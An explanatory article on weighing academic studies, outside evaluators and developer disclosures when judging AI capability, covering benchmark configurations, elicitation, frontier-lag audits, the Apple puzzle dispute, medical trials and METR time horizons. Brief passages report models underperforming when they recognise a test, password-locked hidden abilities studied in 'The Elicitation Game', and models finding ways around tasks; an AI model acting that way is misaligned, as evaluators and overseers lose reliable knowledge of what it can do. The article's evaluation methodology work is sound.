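# How to weigh public research against developer disclosures when estimating what AI can do

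## What a claim about AI capability says

A claim about AI capability is a statement that a given AI system, set up in a given way, can or cannot do a given task at a given level on a given date. Legislators rely on such claims when they write rules for AI, and hospitals and companies rely on them when they decide whether to buy it. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text. They can answer questions, write computer code and, with suitable software around them, carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models.

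Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify*, a paper on how regulators should use AI tests, that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The evidence therefore comes from tests. University researchers publish studies, and nonprofits and government institutes run their own trials. Companies test their models before release, publish some of the results and share others confidentially with selected outsiders. Anyone who wants a single estimate has to decide how far to trust each source, and their results often seem to conflict. Much of the conflict disappears when one writes the claims out in full, because they turn out to concern different systems, tasks or months.

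### Model, configuration, task, level, date

The sentence "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", for example, names an OpenAI model and a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a scoring rule, both fixed so that people can compare models. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things.

The sentence leaves out the configuration, which is everything around the model in a test, including the prompt, the reasoning setting (how long the model works on a problem before it acts), the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives results for two configurations. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending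 on the reasoning setting. In the adapted one, the test software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Every reasoning setting then scored at least 96.7%, and the best score was 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only in the adapted configuration.

OpenAI had already explained the mechanism with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings enabled. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but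 ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, explaining that one compares models through the same minimal interface and the other measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it.

A reported score also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model answers every question in a test correctly on exactly four of five tries. Its average score is 80%, but it scores zero if all five answers must be right and 100% if one is enough. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), include a partial-credit score on one benchmark, the share of questions answered correctly on all five attempts on another (62.5%), and a pass rate on a third where one material factual error fails a whole legal assignment.

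*Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compares four AI systems on 200 patients, half with a form of acute heart failure and half with other causes of breathlessness. When the researchers counted heart failure anywhere in a system's top three suggestions as a diagnosis, every system caught more of the true cases, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek also raised many more false alarms. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, raised far fewer false alarms. The claim "ChatGPT can diagnose heart failure" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version and the scoring rule.

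Dates matter because the best models change within months and academic studies often lag behind them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of the literature, found that the median academic study tests a model well behind the best one available at the time.

Measuring how far one model is behind another requires a common scale. A single benchmark is a poor one, because the top models soon score near 100% and the test no longer distinguishes them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Anthropic's Claude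 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range as well as a score. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the nonprofit METR of how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still excel in its field. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

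### Three meanings of "what AI can do"

Even a claim with all its parts in place can answer the wrong question. People who ask what AI can do may want to know any of these:

- what the released frontier, meaning the most capable models that outsiders can use on a given date, can do when someone sets it up well;
- what the internal frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist inside the companies on that date, released or not, can do;
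- what ordinary users get when they sit down with the product.

Setting a model up well takes real work. This work is called elicitation, and it means getting the model to show the best performance it is capable of. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to tools like a command line or the internet, and generating many answers to pick the best. Testers may also use a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through a task in steps, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. The losses from poor settings also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance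 by 10%, 39% of it remains, and if each reduces it by 5%, 63% remains. They acknowledge that treating the settings as independent is a simplification, since a good setting can make up for a bad one elsewhere.

Outsiders can see little of the most advanced AI models inside developers' labs. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes to publish regular figures and let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI disclosed a little in November 2026, when it published a chart of its models' training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to a further gap on that chart between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

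By that measure, a stronger model exists, but the chart shows little about which tasks it can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

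Ordinary users can get far less from a model than it is capable of. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess at home, most of them with the help of one of three language models. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, and many people then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Exam scores did not predict how well people would do with a model's help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

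### Why a success tells more than a failure

"Can" is a claim about the best case. Write s(m, c, t) for the rate at which model m, in configuration c, succeeds at task t. The model's capability at the task is then

capability(m, t) = the maximum of s(m, c, t) over every configuration c that someone could realistically build.

A test gives the score s for a single configuration c. Apart from chance and scoring errors, that score cannot exceed the model's capability, which is the maximum score across all configurations. One checked success therefore sets a lower bound on capability, while a failure shows only that one configuration failed.

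A success counts as checked only after somebody has ruled out that the model saw the answer in its training data, that the scorer made a mistake, and that the model found a way around doing the task. Even then, it sets a lower bound on capability only at the level the model reached, so one success in fifty attempts shows that the model can sometimes do the task.

A model can fail a task for many reasons that have little to do with ability. The test software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may decline on ethical grounds or stop early with most of its budget unused. It may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test. People have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. This pattern prompted the experiments in *The Elicitation Game*, in which researchers train models to hide an ability behind a password and then test which techniques bring it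 out.

The same rule applies to developers' results. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and hacking, treats a company's own capability test as a lower bound and asks the company to publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions. Barnett and Thiergart find the opposite assumption implicit in the companies' safety plans, which is that if evaluators cannot get a model to do the test tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

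When skilled people try many configurations with a generous budget and none works, a hidden ability becomes less likely. How much less likely depends on the kind of harm being considered. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might justify a negative finding about misuse, because they only need to be better at elicitation than the likely misusers and can have better access, such as the right to retrain the model. For harm that an AI system might cause on its own, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how anyone could show that they had.

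The asymmetry is reversed for claims about reliability. A single failure disproves the claim "This system never misses a heart attack", but no number of successes proves it. A hospital manager can therefore rightly focus on the failures in a set of test results, while a government official worried about dangerous abilities focuses on the successes.

Successes also tend to stay informative for longer than failures. If a model completed a task in 2024, that is still a lower bound on what AI can do in 2026, as long as later models have not lost the ability. The models people use now may be able to do what a 2024 model could not, so an old failure may be almost no evidence about them.

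### "AI fails at clinical diagnosis"

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary study that combines features typical of the papers they audited. In it, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, with a bare question and no reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". That headline could be read as at least four different claims.

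The imaginary study would be enough to support the claim that "GPT-4o mini, with a bare prompt and with reasoning, tools and web search off, did worse than physicians on this set of written cases in early 2026," provided it included physicians for comparison and reported its settings. That is a good finding, but hardly anyone outside the field would want to read about it.

One possible claim about AI capability is that, as of December 2026, no released model, however well set up, matches physicians at diagnosis from written records. To support this, researchers would have to test the best released models in several configurations, with a real effort at elicitation, against physicians who had the same information. One checked success is enough to refute it, and there are some. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model working from real emergency-department records gave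 a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model had only the records and the limited information that the physicians had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine reported that the model was a preview version of o1, which dates from September 2024, so the result is a lower bound on what much stronger successors can do. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of a clinical product called Doctorina on 150 primary-care cases, includes some of those successors. Answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 received the top verdict more often than the physicians' answers did.

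*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* criticizes such contests because physicians have to judge from text that other clinicians wrote, which favors the AI. That is a fair objection to the claim that "AI beats doctors at diagnosis", but not to the narrower claim about diagnosis from written records. A claim about examining patients would need tests with patients. Even "diagnosis from records" is rather broad, because accuracy can vary by disease. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a medical agent called MIRA matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

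Only a trial that randomly assigns people to use AI or go without can settle the claim that people who consult AI about a medical problem identify it no better than people who do not. In such a trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group, which mostly used internet search or its own knowledge, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with AI. But the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind the frontier by 2026, and the result also depends on who uses the AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. A more accurate diagnosis does not establish that patients fare better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a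 trial of 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan primary-care facilities, found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinicians with and without AI assistance (2.2% and 2.0%).

The claim "No AI system anywhere, released or not, matches physicians at diagnosis from written records" could be supported only by tests of models that outsiders cannot use. It is easier to refute, because the best internal models are at least as capable as the best released ones. The success that refutes the claim about released models therefore refutes this one too. If every released model had failed, the question would still be open.

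### Who can see what

Different people hold the evidence for these claims. Developers publish a system card with each new model, which reports their tests of its capability and safety. Some also issue risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about the risks of their models. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how they bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. Some evaluators also see confidential material. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined non-public evidence on how far AI speeds up the company's own research.

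| Kind of source | What it can see | What it comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Academic studies | Released models in the configuration the researchers chose and, in trials, the people who use them | What ordinary users get, if the study includes users; otherwise one configuration of a released model |
| Nonprofits, government institutes and think tanks | Many released models on common tests, and sometimes a model shortly before its release | The released frontier when well set up |
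| System cards and other publications by developers | The developer's own models, with full control of the configuration | The released frontier when well set up, and the internal frontier where the developer reports on unreleased models |
| Confidential disclosures to third-party evaluators | Unreleased models, internal data and staff | The internal frontier |

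## Academic studies and the models they test

By the time an academic study of an AI model appears, developers have usually released a better one. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure the difference. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and found 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mention language models or the best-known products by name. They kept the 18,574 that test at least one named model on an applied task and report a numerical result. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to extract the details from titles and abstracts, and checked its output against 231 papers coded by hand.

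The study compared the ECI score of the most capable model tested in each paper with that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. Across the 12,668 papers where this comparison was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points. The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the median paper's model was about ten months behind the best one available. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, which means the models in papers are improving only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier.

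These figures depend heavily on a guess about when the tests were run. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the median gap is 3.52 points, or less than four months of progress. Perhaps researchers careful enough to report the date also choose better models. Or perhaps most teams run their tests much earlier than 180 days before publication, in which case the headline figure compares their models with ones that did not exist yet. The audit's data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is well established because it stays positive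 under every assumption and on two other capability scales.

Vague model names also add some error. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor took each paper's date into account instead, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor split the shortfall into three parts and deliberately do not add them up. The first is that researchers test an older model, and the second is that they test a cheaper one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. The third is that researchers do not report their settings, so nobody can tell how well they set the model up.

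For the cheaper models, the audit covers 4,014 papers that could have used a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. The median difference is 12.63 points. It could not have been negative, because the group includes only papers for which a stronger model existed. The figure also depends heavily on one pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of the papers and meets the 90-day limit exactly. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, and using that date excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

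The evidence on missing settings is more solid. Among papers with readable full text that tested a reasoning-capable model, 21.2% say whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applies to their model. Readers of the other papers can't rule out poor settings, though the omissions don't show that the researchers used them.

By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested, and the odds of such wording rise by about 23% with each year of publication. General wording would be somewhat justified if a team had tested a broad panel of the best models, but the audit does not separate such studies from those that tested a single weak model.

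*Frontier Lag* also includes an illustration that could be mistaken for a finding. Gringras and Salahshoor start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and apply nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning and tools, to arrive at 9.9%. Nobody ran a model with all nine downgrades. Only three of them come from actual scores on the benchmark, and each of those three also replaces the model with an older one, so some of the apparent effect of settings is due to model age. The other six are estimates based on the nearest published comparisons. Multiplying all nine together also assumes that they act independently. Measuring their combined effect would require running one model on the same tasks while changing the settings one at a time and in combination.

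### Model age

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measures the delay in days rather than in capability. It uses model age, the time between a model's release and the appearance of the study that tested it, and counts from the newest model when a study covers several. In 40 studies that appeared in the year to 17 July 2026, the median model age was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post before peer review. The remaining item was a laboratory report. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only three studies had clearly rerun any tests on a newer model.

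Model age can be high even when the capability gap at the time of testing is zero. If a team tests the best model in the world in the week of its release and publishes 13 months later, the model age is about 395 days. Someone who wants to know what AI can do today cares about that age plus the time since publication.

Iacono's medians describe only those 40 studies. The sample is purposive, meaning that Iacono picked the studies by judgement, to cover a wide range of tasks and kinds of publication. To estimate a rate for a whole field, a researcher needs to know what chance each paper had of entering the sample. Iacono had no fixed search terms and kept no full record of rejected papers, and a chatbot helped to find candidates. Someone else looking for variety could have found a quite different median, and no margin of error covers that kind of difference. All 40 studies include an OpenAI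 model, for instance, which doesn't mean that all AI research does. The preprint figure is especially fragile because it comes from 14 papers, and three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested models that were at least 455 days old.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. For about half of them, they could calculate the time from the release of the newest model named to publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Randomised trials are usually the most trusted kind of evidence in medicine, but 62% of those that named a model had tested a family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Only half of the trials that named a model specified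 the version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag to the choice of model rather than to slow trials, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies of such families. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 22 trials and because their method credits each study with the newest release in the family at the time of publication. A trial that used GPT-4 in 2023 and came out in 2025 therefore counts as a test of whichever GPT-4 release was newest in 2025. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current, and took two years, counts as having chosen a discontinued family. Slow research could produce both patterns. Their practical advice, to design trials so that the model can be replaced, does not depend on which explanation is right.

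### From "the study found failure" to "AI cannot do it"

None of these audits shows that any particular study reached the wrong answer. They do show how much a reader has to assume in order to turn a study's result into a claim about AI today. Suppose a paper reports that a model failed at some task. The conclusion "AI cannot do it" follows only if all of these are true:

1. The failure was real, so the task had a solution and the scoring was correct.
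2. The task represents the ability named in the conclusion.
3. The same model would also have failed in every other realistic configuration.
4. Every better model available at the time would have failed too.
5. So would every model released since.

The age of the model matters only for the last two. A study can use the newest model and still set an impossible task or measure the wrong thing. If the task does not represent the ability being studied, neither success nor failure on it is informative. A separate research literature examines whether tests measure what they are supposed to. In *Measuring what matters* (2025), Andrew Bean, who also led the medical trial discussed below, and many co-authors reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recommended eight improvements to their design. Gringras and Salahshoor describe that review as examining whether a benchmark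 such as HumanEval is a valid measure of coding ability, while their own audit examines whether an old model's score on it is evidence about current AI.

### Apple's puzzles

A 2025 dispute shows how the other assumptions can fail when the models are nearly new. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present.

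The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had no tools. Their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below the token limit. The Apple researchers suggested that current approaches may be hitting fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the findings. One of the main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was less than four months old at the time, so there was little reason to criticize the study for testing old models.

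*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not finding one, so the first assumption in the list clearly failed.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is less conclusive. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks takes 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. But most models had already collapsed before nine disks, where the answer still fits easily. Lawsen argues that models cut long answers short on their own, and he quotes an output that ends "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Models reportedly failed at 15 disks when they had to write out every move, but when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints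 the solution, they nearly always got it right in the few trials he ran.

The Apple researchers responded in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and defended the rest. They point out that on eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length. River Crossing accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Giving the models the solution method did not help. The researchers compare solving the puzzles without writing a program to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the working. That is a reasonable way to study how models reason, but it limits the conclusion to models working without tools.

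Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed most of the difficulty of producing a long answer, but the model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. It did worse when two copies solved the puzzle in conversation. On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Apple was therefore partly right about Hanoi, but the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty in River Crossing.

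Five months after Apple's paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a flawless solution for 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The researchers split the task into single steps, gave each step to separate model calls, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and accepted a move only once it led a vote by a large enough margin. Long tasks need this sort of error correction because small error rates compound. Lawsen calculates that a model which gets 99.99% of its tokens right will get a 10,000-token answer fully right about 37% of the time.

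The million-move solution refutes the claim that systems built from language models cannot carry out long solutions. It does not contradict Apple's measurements, because people designed the division into steps and the error checking. Several reasoning models of early 2025, working alone and without tools, did make mistakes on medium-sized Hanoi puzzles well before they reached their token limits, and that finding has held up after all the replies. The talk of fundamental barriers went far beyond this finding, which concerns reliability in one configuration.

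### What an old study can still show

Papers that tested old models are still worth considering because, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, using an outdated model does not make a paper's conclusion false. They did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a better model, and perhaps many would not. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. A reader who dismisses a discouraging paper because its model is old should be equally ready to question an encouraging one that makes a claim about current accuracy.

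Iacono offers a better approach, which is to judge the currency of each claim instead of the age of the whole paper. Claim currency is how far a conclusion still holds after models, tools and products have changed. Scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something can go out of date with a single release. So can findings about how a product behaves, such as what it refuses to answer, because companies change their products often. Typical errors may persist even as scores improve. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust a chatbot or how a hospital adapts its routines, often last longest. Iacono presents this as a proposal and has not tested how quickly each kind of claim ages.

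In academic research, controlled studies of people have the best chance of producing findings that still hold after the model they tested is replaced. These findings can also become outdated, because participants respond partly to the model. This is also true of trials that measure programmers' speed.

### Which findings of the medical trial depend on the model

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which members of the public assessed medical scenarios with or without a chatbot. They registered their plan in advance and named the models they tested. But the newest of those models, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026. That model age of about 21 months is more than twice the median in Iacono's sample.

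The models' 94.9% success rate when working alone is still a lower bound, and a newer model could improve on it by only about five percentage points.

The much lower rate for people using the models, under 34.5%, depends partly on the model and partly on the people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, so at most about half of those mentions made it into people's final answers. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and people kept the same share of its suggestions, they would be right about half the time. That is only about as often as the control group, which was right a little under half the time, judging by the reported odds.

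A chatbot from 2026 might ask better questions than the older models in the trial, or give one clear answer where they listed several, and people might then keep more of what it suggests. The trial cannot show whether they do, so its 34.5% figure should not be used to estimate what patients get from AI now. The figure is still a strong reason to doubt that better medical knowledge in the model would be enough by itself.

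The finding that people left out important symptoms will probably hold for longer, because most of them have no medical training and do not know which details matter. But a model that asks about the missing symptoms could make up for this. The most durable finding may be that exam scores did not predict how well people would do with a model's help. Refuting it would take another trial with people rather than a higher exam score for a new model.

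### What to discount

A reader can weigh an old study's conclusions by imagining the study rerun with today's best model, well set up, and everything else unchanged. Conclusions that could plausibly change deserve less weight, and the rest can be kept.

| Part of an old result | How much to discount it for age |
|---|---|
| What a named model did in a stated configuration on a given date | Not at all |
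| A checked success | Not at all, as a lower bound on what AI can do |
| A failure, score or ranking used as a claim about AI today | Almost entirely, once much stronger models are available |
| A typical kind of error | Partly, until someone has retested a few representative cases |
| An effect on people who use AI | Only as far as it depends on what the model did |

The swap shows which conclusions to discount, but how much to discount them depends on how much newer models have improved at the task. Faults in the test itself need separate treatment because newer models don't fix them. An unsolvable puzzle, for example, was already worthless as evidence when the paper came out.

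It is sometimes hard to predict how using a successor model would affect a result, such as the share of suggestions that patients keep. When that happens, Iacono advises researchers to choose a few telling cases in advance, rerun them on a successor model, and publish the new result beside the original, whether or not it differs.

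## Nonprofits, government institutes and think tanks

Few academics rerun their tests when a new model comes out, but a handful of nonprofits and government institutes do so routinely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models going back to 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks and combines the results with other people's in its capabilities index.

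Many other organisations that publish on AI capability, especially think tanks, run few or no tests. They collect and explain results, and build forecasts on them. For example, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the view of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, that METR's benchmark is the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Such forecasts can be well reasoned, but they add no measurements, and if the benchmark is misleading, forecasts based on it will be too.

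The same organisation can run its own tests and comment on results from others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, and the AI Security Institute relies on outside data for its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. So it is better to check who ran the test behind each number than to sort whole organisations into testers and commentators.

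### What outside testers add

Repeating a test over time shows a trend that a single study can't. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. The institute also found that non-experts who used AI to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

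Two organisations measuring the same trend can check each other's results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October of that year. The two measures use different tasks and statistics, so the fact that both show an acceleration supports the conclusion that progress sped up, though they differ on how much. Both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers and would miss slower progress on other work.

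Outside testers can also compare companies, which is hard using the companies' own publications because each chooses its own tests and settings. Epoch AI's index scores models from different companies on one scale. Since November 2026, the index has used a Bayesian statistical model, which combines the data with explicit starting assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

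Some outside testers also get access to models before release. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users do not see.

The AI Security Institute has this sort of access too, but its trends report is of limited use for judging a particular model. The report tracks the best result so far and avoids comparing named models or developers. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, for good reasons, so outsiders cannot check them. The institute says it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. Testing models with a basic setup may be one reason, since the institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over such a setup. The newest models in the report date from October 2025,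 so the failures it records are weak evidence of what AI cannot do in December 2026.

### Access on the companies' terms

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can attach conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none had the right to approve the published report. They received a draft a week in advance, for notice only. But each company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Each could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report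 omits some supporting details without a flag.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful author might well cut such a claim anyway, but omitting only unflattering claims biases a report even if every remaining sentence is true.

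These terms give readers little reason to doubt the bad news METR published, since the companies had a chance to correct it. But they make the absence of bad news weaker evidence. A reader can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left, and a company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

Companies also control how long evaluators have to test a model. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR says that one time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, because the test software breaks, tasks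 need repair and people have to check suspicious runs by hand. That leaves little time for elicitation, so a rushed test before release gives a lower bound on what the model can do, possibly well below its actual ability.

These organizations have limited capacity, so even some released models go unmeasured. In spring 2026, METR's page listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, but a missing measurement doesn't imply that a model is weak.

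### When the tests become too easy

METR's time horizon is the most closely watched measurement from any of these organisations. To produce it, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). With b = 0.8, it is between five and six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and the model usually finishes much faster.

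Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
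| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

Estimating a model's horizon h requires both tasks that the model mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. If it fails hardly any, almost every large value of h fits the data, and the upper end of the interval rises. This had happened with Claude Opus 4.5. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The model's estimated horizon barely changed, but the upper end of its interval is now about half as high.

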